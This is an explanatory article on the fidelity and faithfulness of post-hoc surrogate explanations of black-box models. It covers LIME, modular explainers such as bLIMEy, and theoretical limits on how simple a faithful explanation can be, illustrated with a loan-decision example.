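# The fidelity of post-hoc explanations of black-box models, and modular explainers

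## What post-hoc explanations are and what fidelity means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. In most cases it comes from a second, much simpler procedure that imitates or summarises the model's outputs, and people read that procedure in place of the model. Because the procedure is separate from the model, the explanation can describe the model incorrectly. Fidelity is the usual measure of how closely the explanation agrees with the model.

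### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model that takes in forty facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and returns a probability of default. The bank turns one applicant down because her probability is high, and she asks why. The loan officer cannot answer from the model itself, which combines the forty numbers through several hundred decision trees. So the bank runs a second program that makes up a few thousand applicants who resemble her, records the model's output for each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. The two largest weights belong to "debt above 40% of income" and "two missed payments", and the bank lists these two factors in its letter to her.

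The bank's model is a black box, meaning that people can feed it inputs and see its outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. The second program works in either case because it needs only query access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, for instance to compute how fast the output changes as each input changes. According to Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, these methods give explanations better tailored to the model but work on fewer models.

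The short weighted sum is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that an analyst fits to the black box's outputs and then reads as the explanation. It is also a local explanation, since it concerns one decision and the cases near it. A global explanation would cover the model's behaviour over all applicants, for example with a single decision tree that imitates the model. Neither can replace the other, since income may drive most decisions and still hardly matter for an applicant whose income is so high that no realistic change in it would move her score.

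The bank could have avoided the second program by using a model that is readable by design, such as a points table or a small decision tree, which is its own explanation. Rudin thinks institutions should do this whenever the stakes are high, and denies that doing so must reduce accuracy. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. She reports that it is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give a mostly practical reply in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They say that firms that assess loans and insurance risks usually lack the staff to build competitive readable models, so they take a black box off the shelf and explain it afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that someone also has to check the claim that a model is readable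 by design. For example, researchers once read the attention weights inside language networks as a built-in record of which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

In the United States the applicant's question has legal force, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, applied this duty to lenders that use complex algorithms in its guidance *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders still have to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute. Bank supervisors have similar concerns. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from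 the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and susceptibility to misleading explanations among the weaknesses of existing techniques. An explanation can have any one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own term.

### Fidelity as agreement between outputs

The narrow definition of fidelity goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. When choosing each split, it can generate new examples and use the network as an oracle to label them, so it always has enough data. TREPAN does not require the network to have any particular internal structure, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could be used on other opaque models too. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree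 and the network classify the same way. For a network that diagnosed heart disease, fidelity was 94.1%.

When a model outputs a number rather than a class, researchers often measure fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), for example, surrogates for a neural network that marks written work reached an R² of .81 to .95 on held-out responses, so they failed to reproduce 5% to 19% of the variation in the network's marks.

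A fidelity score holds only for the set of inputs on which it was measured. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict Californian house prices using districts in the middle 80% of the income range. Linear surrogates reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs within that range, but only 29% in the poorest tenth of districts. A bank that reports a fidelity of 0.9 therefore gives incomplete information unless it also describes the inputs, such as simulated applicants close to the one whose decision is being explained.

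The literature also uses "fidelity" more broadly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, uses it for whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) defines it as a degree of faithfulness, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats fidelity, faithfulness and truthfulness as one concept. This usage makes it easy to mistake a percentage computed from outputs for a finding about the model's reasons. "Faithfulness" is the better word for whether an explanation reflects what the model relies on. Anyone who can query the model can compute fidelity in the narrow sense, but faithfulness has to be inferred.

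### Where fidelity comes apart from its neighbours

Accuracy is the easiest property to separate from fidelity. It compares outputs with the correct answers, while fidelity compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree was right about 81.8% of patients and agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a second task, recognising the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was right on 87.6% of examples but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. The task had two classes and the network was right on 90.6% of examples, so the tree must have been right and the network wrong on about 6%. Those correct predictions count as errors when the tree is used to explain the network, because a high-fidelity surrogate should repeat the model's mistakes, including any the bank's model makes about the applicant.

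Eshbaugh's work on medical insurance costs shows the opposite mismatch. A linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's outputs, but its R² against the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. On this dataset, at least, the surrogate imitated the network closely but lost the network's accuracy advantage over the linear model.

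Faithfulness is harder to separate from fidelity, and the difference matters more. Suppose a simplified version of the bank's model refuses everyone with two or more missed payments and uses no other information. Suppose also that in the bank's records, every customer with two or more missed payments has an account less than three years old, and no other customer does. A surrogate that refuses everyone with an account that new will match the model on every record, so its fidelity is 100%. The bank's letter will then tell the applicant that her account is too new, but if she waits three years with the missed payments still on file, the model will refuse her again. A single query about an old account with two missed payments would reveal the surrogate's error, but the records the bank used to measure fidelity include no such customer.

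Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, found that race affected the model's output, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so in Rudin's view a linear model of it could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Her point is that the linear model was not enough evidence to establish what COMPAS, which is proprietary, computes.

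Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that would let us infer shared reasoning from matching predictions, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The account-age surrogate shows that matching predictions don't guarantee shared reasoning. But if a surrogate's outputs differ from the model's, it cannot be computing the same thing. Low fidelity therefore counts against an explanation, whereas high fidelity is only evidence for it, and that evidence is weak when correlated features never vary separately in the test inputs.

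Two models can agree more closely in their outputs than in their reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models in pairs on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They first correlated the models' outputs, then deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and correlated the resulting shifts. The median squared correlation was .718 for the outputs and .451 for the shifts, so models that gave the same answer often depended on different sentences. Part of the gap arises because two models that both tend to answer correctly will have correlated outputs for that reason alone. The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same right answer, and it reversed where both models were correct. The study also used full-sized language models as surrogates for one another, not small surrogates,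 so its figures apply to the loan case only by analogy.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but they have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a post atheist, so an evaluator who graded explanations by plausibility would have marked this one down. It was still useful, because it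 showed that the classifier had learned quirks of its dataset.

People therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it plausible. Researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

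Stability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same explanation when someone repeats it or changes the input slightly. A program that printed "debt too high" on every refusal letter would be perfectly stable but could have very low fidelity. A surrogate trained on randomly generated applicants can be unstable even if it matches the model equally well each time. If missed payments and account age usually vary together in the samples, it may put its weight on missed payments in one run and on account age in the next. The applicant could then receive two different letters about one decision, at most one of them right. This sampling is one reason to study how uncertain explanations are, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) does. Instability is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove an error. Two almost identical applicants can fall on different sides of a threshold inside the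 model and be refused for different reasons, and a faithful explainer should then explain their refusals differently.

### From one extracted tree to any classifier

TREPAN imitated a whole network with one small tree. Twenty years later, Ribeiro and colleagues gave up that global aim and introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method meant to explain the predictions of any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". The program that wrote the bank's letter works roughly like LIME, fitting a small linear model near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They asked instead for local fidelity, which is agreement with the model near the case being explained.

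They also described the method in a general form that leaves open the kind of simple model, the measure of disagreement and the measure of complexity. They used sparse linear models in their own experiments and left other choices to future work. A modular explainer builds on this general form by using separate components, such as one that turns the input into readable features and another that generates the sample cases. An engineer can replace or test each component without changing the rest.

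This leaves two questions. Why is fidelity so often low, even when the surrogate only has to match the model near a single input? And how much of the lost agreement does replacing a component with a better one restore?

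## The components of a surrogate explainer

Answering both questions requires looking at how a surrogate explainer works, because it can lose agreement with the model at several points between the input and the finished explanation. LIME is the obvious example because it is short and dozens of later explainers are modified versions of it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

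### One photograph, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The black box, Google's image-recognition network Inception, gave its highest probabilities to "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Its first choice was wrong, so the explanation had to show what made the guitar look electric.

LIME starts by cutting the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Suppose there are 50 of these segments. Each one gets a switch, where 1 means that the segment keeps its original pixels and 0 means that LIME paints it grey, so the original photograph is a row of fifty 1s. These switches are the interpretable representation, the human-readable features in which LIME states its explanation. LIME uses them because a person can understand "the patch with the fretboard" more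 easily than one of the thousands of colour values that the network takes in.

LIME then makes altered copies of the photograph by setting switches to 0 at random. In the original paper, it randomly picks how many segments to keep, then which ones. Knab and colleagues describe a simpler rule that switches each segment on or off independently. If there are 50 segments and each has an even chance of being kept, nearly every copy made under the simpler rule keeps between 15 and 35, so hardly any looks much like the original photograph. Under the original rule, about one copy in eight keeps 45 or more.

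LIME runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "electric guitar". It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original photograph. Then it fits a weighted sum that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches, using at most ten segments. Segments with large positive coefficients raised the probability of "electric guitar" when they were present in the copies. LIME shows those segments and greys out the rest of the picture. Here they included the fretboard, which electric and acoustic guitars share, so the mistake was understandable. LIME fits separate surrogates to explain "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador".

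LIME took about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction in 2016. With 5,000 samples, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. These times depend on how many samples LIME draws and how long the black box takes to make each prediction, not on the size of the training data.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the general method as one optimisation problem:

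$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input to explain, here the photograph's pixel values, and $f$ is the black box, which returns the probability of one chosen class. $G$ is the family of simple models that the engineer allows, such as all linear models or all decision trees, and $g$ is one candidate from it. The function $\pi_x$ measures how close a sample is to $x$, so it defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ within that neighbourhood, and a lower loss means higher local fidelity. $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity of $g$, for instance its number of non-zero coefficients or the depth of a tree. The operator argmin selects the candidate whose loss and complexity have the smallest sum, and this candidate is the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

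For linear surrogates they used a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of samples, and each sample has two forms. The network receives the altered photograph $z$, and the surrogate $g$ receives the matching row of switches $z'$. The surrogate adds up the coefficients of the segments that are on, so $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $w$ is the list of coefficients. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.

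The kernel width $\sigma$ strongly affects the weights. If LIME measures ordinary straight-line distance between rows of switches, $D^2$ is the number of grey segments. With $\sigma = 5$, a copy with 5 grey segments gets a weight of 0.82 and a copy with 25 gets 0.37. With $\sigma = 2$, the weights are 0.29 and 0.002. The nearer copy counts about twice as much as the other when $\sigma = 5$ and about 150 times as much when $\sigma = 2$, so the two settings can produce different surrogates from the same samples. The weights must be computed from the inputs, because a kernel that compared outputs would give little weight to the copies on which the network changed its answer, which reveal what the answer depended on. Knab and colleagues describe the kernel in words as comparing the model's outputs, but their formula compares inputs, as the original does.

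Ribeiro and colleagues limit complexity by setting $\Omega$ to zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for any other. In the guitar example, $K$ was 10. Finding the best ten segments out of 50 by trying every combination would take about ten billion fits. LIME instead selects ten segments with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected segments by ordinary least squares. These ten segments are not guaranteed to be the best, so the search can reduce fidelity even when a good ten-segment surrogate exists.

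The whole procedure did well in early tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them to at most ten words per prediction so that they knew which words each model used. On average, LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words. But the conditions were favourable, because the classifiers took words as inputs and LIME explained them in words, so translating the features lost no information. LIME could also list ten words, as many as the models could use.

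The engineer also decides how to turn $x$ into switches and how to draw the samples. Neither decision has its own symbol in the formula, so the engineer can easily adopt LIME's defaults for both without noticing that there was a choice.

### What an engineer is free to change

In their position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model and distinguished three kinds of flexibility.

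Model flexibility means an explainer can explain any model. The bank can choose whichever model predicts default best, and it can later replace its decision trees with a neural network without changing the format of its letters. It can also compare the two models, because their explanations use the same terms.

Explanation flexibility means being able to choose the form and size of the explanation. An applicant may want only the factors that counted against her, while an engineer looking for bugs also needs the factors that counted in her favour. People also differ in how much detail they can take in: Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A model designed to be readable fixes the format in advance, whereas a surrogate explainer can produce several formats for the same black box and keep the one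 with the highest measured fidelity. It can also withhold an explanation whose fidelity is too low.

Representation flexibility is the freedom to explain a model in features it does not use. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two classifiers that judge whether a text is positive. One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in sequence. The LSTM's inputs were embeddings, long lists of numbers with no readable meaning, but LIME could still explain both classifiers with a bar chart of words. For the LSTM, it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two together made the sentence positive. This is a reasonable summary, but the chart cannot show interactions, where the effect of one word depends on another. A reader could easily conclude that "bad" is favourable by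 itself.

The position paper also acknowledged some limits. A flexible model may use the same feature in opposite ways for different inputs, so two correct local explanations can seem to contradict each other. A black box may also be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, however good the post-hoc explanation is.

### Dividing the procedure into modules

LIME's formula allowed more freedom than its software, which came as a single tool whose default behaviour often couldn't be changed without editing the source code. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) complained in *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself") that people treated LIME as if it were the whole family of surrogate explainers. They divided the family's common procedure into three modules and treated LIME as one particular setting of them. The interpretable representation translates inputs into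 readable features and, where necessary, back again. Data sampling generates cases around the explained input and queries the black box. Explanation generation weights the samples, reduces the number of features, fits the simple model and reads the explanation from it.

Henin and Le Métayer (2019), in *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)*, had two components, sampling and generation. Their aim was to classify and compare explanation methods of all kinds, while Sokol and colleagues wanted to build one kind, and for that purpose they gave the representation a module of its own. Knab and colleagues use four steps, because they separate fitting the surrogate from presenting the result. In the guitar example, the three schemes divide the work like this:

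| Task | Two-part scheme | bLIMEy | Four-step scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the photograph into segments | no separate component | interpretable representation | feature generation |
| Grey out segments, query the network | sampling | data sampling | sample generation |
| Weight the copies, fit the sparse sum | generation | explanation generation | feature attribution |
| Show the chosen segments | generation | explanation generation | explanation representation |

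The finer divisions are useful because people change these parts separately. Knab and colleagues sorted 48 variants of LIME by the steps each one alters, and about twenty alter only one. Others, such as audioLIME, which explains models that classify music, alter two. audioLIME changes the segmentation by splitting a recording into sources such as piano, vocals and drums, and it lets the user listen to the explanation instead of looking at a picture.

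None of the schemes has a separate component for the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood depends on both the sampler, which generates the cases, and the kernel, which weights them, but bLIMEy and the four-step scheme both put the kernel in a later module than the sampler. An engineer who changes the sampler but keeps the old kernel width therefore changes the neighbourhood, perhaps without meaning to.

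### The case for modularity and its price

Sokol and colleagues first argue from the "no free lunch" theorem that no single explainer can be best everywhere. The theorem gives them less support than they suggest, because it concerns performance averaged over every possible problem. A bank, for example, only has to explain models of loan applicants, and one explainer could still be the best for every model it will ever use. Experiments are needed to show whether the choice of components matters in practice, and those in *bLIMEy* are small. They consist of plots from two datasets, one of flower measurements and one of artificial points in two interlocking crescents. In the first, some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest boundary between classes. In the second, a small decision tree followed a curved boundary that a linear surrogate could not. The plots show that a component can make a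 visible difference, but they come with no fidelity scores to measure its size.

A better argument is that engineers can trace a fault to the part that causes it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, found randomness in them but, according to Sokol and colleagues, did not identify its root cause. Sokol and colleagues traced one source to the way LIME handles tables. Suppose the bank's explainer sorts debt into three bins: under 20% of income, 20% to 40%, and over 40%. To invent an applicant, LIME first picks a bin, say "over 40%". The bank's model needs an actual figure, so LIME draws one at random from a bell curve fitted to the data in that bin and cut off at its edges. It may draw 41% for one invented applicant and 70% for another. The bank's model may then give them very different probabilities of default, but the surrogate has to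 predict the same number for both because all their bins are the same. Someone who treated LIME as one indivisible tool could see that the letters varied from run to run, but would have little idea which part to repair.

Engineers can also test the parts separately. Before fitting any surrogate, the bank could check whether applicants in the same bin tend to get similar outputs, and whether the invented applicants include both approvals and refusals. If either check fails, a better simple model is unlikely to help much. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) describes slides, videos and programming exercises that teach this approach. The exercises use FAT Forensics, a free Python toolkit for inspecting the fairness, accountability and transparency of models. Students evaluate each component alone and then combined with the others, since a part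 that works well alone may not work well with the rest.

A modular explainer gives the user more decisions to get wrong. For tabular data, the course exercises offer two ways to form readable features (bins that each hold a quarter of the data, or regions found by a decision tree), two samplers and two kinds of simple model. These options make eight possible explainers, even before the user sets a kernel width or a limit on complexity. An engineer who does not understand the options may do worse than the defaults. An unscrupulous one could try all eight and send the applicant whichever explanation suits the bank. The course designers accept part of this objection. They see a surrogate as a diagnostic tool that becomes an explainer only when its user understands its properties and can interpret its output. They also think off-the-shelf explainers may perform poorly on particular tasks.

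Published research gives users limited help with these decisions. Knab and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to identify a suitable variant of LIME. They found no available code for about half of the variants they reviewed, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Such a comparison can show that a change improved on the defaults, but not whether another published change would have done better. Researchers still need to run fair comparisons, which modularity would make easy because they could swap one component and hold the rest fixed.

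### How one choice limits the others

Sokol and colleagues call their modules algorithmically independent, which is true of the code but only partly true of the results, as the order of the first two modules shows. With a photograph, translation has to come before sampling, because changing pixels at random would produce noise, whereas switching segments off gives recognisable versions of the same picture. Once the engineer has fixed the replacement colour, each row of switches also translates back to exactly one altered photograph. Text works the same way, with words in place of segments.

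Tabular data can be sampled before or after it is binned, because its columns already mean something to a person. The bank's explainer can invent an applicant with a debt of 52%, query the model, and only then record that 52% falls in the "over 40%" bin. It therefore never has to turn a bin back into a figure, the step that Sokol and colleagues blamed for the randomness. However, applicants in the same bin can still get different outputs, and a new random sample can still give a new explanation. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes the procedure repeatable by using the same sample every time, but it does not show that the sample was a good one.

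Sampling first also means that the sampler itself must keep its samples near the applicant. When LIME switches off segments of a photograph, every sample is a version of the original, so the samples are local to some degree whatever the kernel does. For tables, LIME gets a similar effect by keeping only the bins that contain the applicant and recoding each invented applicant as 1 where she shares a bin with the real one and 0 where she does not. A sampler that works on the raw figures doesn't have this recoding to keep its samples local. But if it stays so near that the model gives every invented applicant almost the same probability of refusal, the surrogate has too little variation to learn from.

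Sokol and colleagues argue that a comparison published by Laugel and colleagues changed more than the sampler, which made the two methods incomparable. Laugel and colleagues replaced LIME's sampler with an explicitly local one and compared the results with LIME, but they ran LIME with its binning switched off. That also removed the recoding, and with it much of LIME's locality. This left LIME with the kernel and a sampler whose spread came from the whole dataset.

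The binning also affects the simple model. With 0-or-1 features, a linear surrogate's coefficient shows whether, for example, having a debt above 40% of income raises or lowers the predicted risk compared with having any lower debt. Without binning, the surrogate might have one coefficient per pound of income and another per missed payment, and the engineer would have to put both features on a common scale before anyone could rank them. A linear surrogate also needs features that are reasonably independent of one another. A decision tree avoids the problem of scale and finds its own cut-off points as it grows, so it can replace part of the representation and may make a separate set of bins unnecessary.

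The form of a surrogate's output determines what it can explain. LIME's surrogate predicts the probability of one class, so it can explain why the network predicted "electric guitar". Explaining why the network did not predict "acoustic guitar" requires either comparing two surrogates or using a simple model that predicts both classes together.

Later components cannot recover information that the representation leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model's prediction depends on the tone of the whole picture, but the explainer's only features are whether each patch is present or grey. Drawing more samples, adjusting the kernel or replacing the linear surrogate with a tree would still produce an explanation in terms of patches.

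## Why a simpler explanation must disagree with the model somewhere

Better features, samples and weights can bring a surrogate closer to the black box, but only up to the best agreement that a surrogate of its size can reach. There are good arguments that this limit is usually below 100% when the model is complicated and the explanation has to hold for every input, but they show much less about how far below 100% it is.

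### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that should reproduce most of what the black box does. If an explanation reproduced all of it, the bank could discard its several hundred decision trees and use the explanation to make its decisions. But people can read the explanation, so the bank's model would not have been too complicated to understand. If the model is too complicated for anyone to understand, every readable explanation must disagree with it for some applicants.

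The argument is weakest where it moves from "gives the same outputs" to "is the same model". Two programs can return identical outputs and work quite differently, and several hundred trees might compute a short rule. Rudin avoids this problem in a parenthesis by counting any model with a perfect readable explanation as interpretable. But under that definition, nobody can tell from a model's size whether the argument applies to it. The argument also doesn't cover models that are black boxes only because a company keeps them secret. A secret model could be a three-line points table, and an outsider who guessed the table would have an explanation with no errors.

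Rudin concludes that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is a little too quick, because the bank can check with one query whether the surrogate and the model give the same output for this applicant, and withhold the letter if they don't. But the query can't show whether the letter gives the right reasons. The account-age surrogate described earlier matched the model on every record and still gave the wrong reasons. The share of misleading letters could therefore be lower than 10% or much higher.

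### How short an error-free explanation can be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the argument precise by replacing "simple" with a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $g$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$K(g) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. Switching to a different universal computer or programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the function, so the choice hardly matters for large models.

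Rao proves that an explanation with no errors needs a complexity of at least $K(f)$, where $f$ is the model. If an explanation's complexity is lower than that by more than a fixed constant, it differs from the model on at least one input. The proof is that if an explanation $g$ agrees with $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ also computes $f$, so $K(f)$ can't be greater than $K(g)$. Because $K$ depends on the function and not on the file that stores it, this version also covers a large model that computes a short rule.

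The theorem considers every possible input, and a single disagreement is enough to satisfy it. A shorter explanation can therefore still score 100% on the bank's records if it is wrong only for applicants who never appear in them. Suppose there are ten million possible applicants, and the bank's model refuses exactly those with two or more missed payments, except that it reverses the decision for a thousand applicants picked at random. Any error-free explanation has to identify those thousand, which takes about 15,000 bits. The plain rule about missed payments omits them and still agrees with the model on 99.99% of applicants. Rao also concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error together. The theorem about complexity is not enough to support that conclusion, because, as this example shows, an explanation can be much simpler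 than the model and still have negligible error.

No program can compute $K$ for arbitrary functions, so an engineer can't use it to find how short an explanation of a given model could be. The model's written size is a poor substitute. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) measured how complex an ordinary-language description had to be to capture a formula faithfully, using formulas of 3 to 17 elements that a program had found by fitting data. Longer formulas tended to need more complex descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.28. The range of sizes was narrow, so the relationship could be stronger among models that differ more in size.

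The number of features may matter more than the size of the model. Rao considers functions whose rate of change is limited, and explains them by dividing the input space into a grid and giving one value per cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the explanation must stay within 0.05 of the model. With two features, 15 divisions per feature are enough, which makes 225 cells. With the bank's forty features, the same method needs 64 divisions per feature and about $10^{72}$ cells. However, this is an upper bound, and a particular model can have a much simpler explanation. For example, a weighted sum of forty features can be just as smooth, and forty coefficients and a constant describe it completely.

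An explanation with very few errors can still fail badly if those errors lie close together. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if a single simplified explanation is wrong in a region where few inputs fall, a modest shift of the inputs towards that region raises its measured error, even though the model hasn't changed. Eshbaugh's linear surrogates for house prices, for example, matched the network much less closely in the poorest districts than in middle-income ones. If a bank started lending to a new group of customers, the error of an explainer that had tested well could rise in the same way.

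### A bound for systems that generate text and images

Rao treats a model as a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Language models and image generators choose their outputs partly at random, so explaining one completely means explaining the probability it gives to every possible output. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit for these systems that also takes their performance into account. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate those probabilities to any desired precision. In slightly simplified notation, their theorem is:

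$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(X)] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\log(\ell(X)+1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c$$

$X$ is an input, such as a prompt, and $Y$ is an output that actually occurs with it in the environment where people use the system. $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the system gives to that output. Its negative logarithm is the log perplexity, which is low when the system performs well. $\ell(X)$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on $X$. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that turns $X$ into $Y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the environment. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the system. Apart from $c$ and a logarithmic term, the log perplexity plus the explanation length is at least the complexity of the environment.

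Someone who has the explanation can calculate $Q$ and use it to compress $Y$, giving shorter codewords to likelier outputs. The codeword for $Y$ takes about $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ bits. A computer can rebuild $Y$ from $X$ using the explanation and the codeword, so together they amount to a program for $Y$, apart from a few bits that mark where one ends and the other begins. Their combined length, including those bits, must be at least the complexity of $Y$, which is the length of the shortest such program. If outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's log perplexity is 6,000 bits, the explanation needs roughly 4,000 bits.

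Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can't read or remember very long ones. The weights of an open language model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but seven billion weights at 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits. By their estimate, a person reading without a break gets through about 4 billion bits of English a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. The theorem also rules out a long explanation with a regular pattern, because a short program could generate the pattern, and that program would be a short explanation, which the theorem already excludes.

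The limit is weaker than this summary suggests. The shortest program that produces an output is never much longer than the output, because a program can contain the output and print it. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. That length could be very long for an image with millions of pixels, but it is at most about a page for a one-page reply. The bank's model returns one short number per applicant, so the theorem requires almost nothing when applied to one decision at a time. The 14 years of reading show only that one particular explanation is useless, so another complete explanation could still be useful.

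The theorem also assumes that the environment is complex in a way that a good system can learn. If the outputs were coin tosses, their complexity would be high, but even the best system would have high log perplexity, and "all outputs are equally likely" would be a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesise that no short program produces good text. Their reason is that text generation wasn't good enough before large language models. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful explanations to future work, and recommend that researchers aim to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

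### Trading coverage for agreement

An explanation can avoid some errors by covering fewer inputs. Its coverage is the share of inputs for which it is meant to hold, and a local surrogate has low coverage by design. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a simple model as an explanation of a black box only within a stated region, and only if its error there and its complexity both stay under set limits.

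Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe how complexity, fidelity and coverage trade off. For any given coverage there is a Pareto frontier, the set of surrogates whose fidelity can't be improved without making them more complex. Reducing the coverage allows higher fidelity at the same complexity, because the surrogate has less of the black box to imitate. An engineer can fix the region and the number of coefficients and look for the highest fidelity, or set a minimum fidelity and see how far the region can grow before the surrogate becomes too complex. If two surrogates have equal fidelity and complexity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with higher coverage because the user learns more from it, whereas an accurate surrogate for a tiny region may be of little use.

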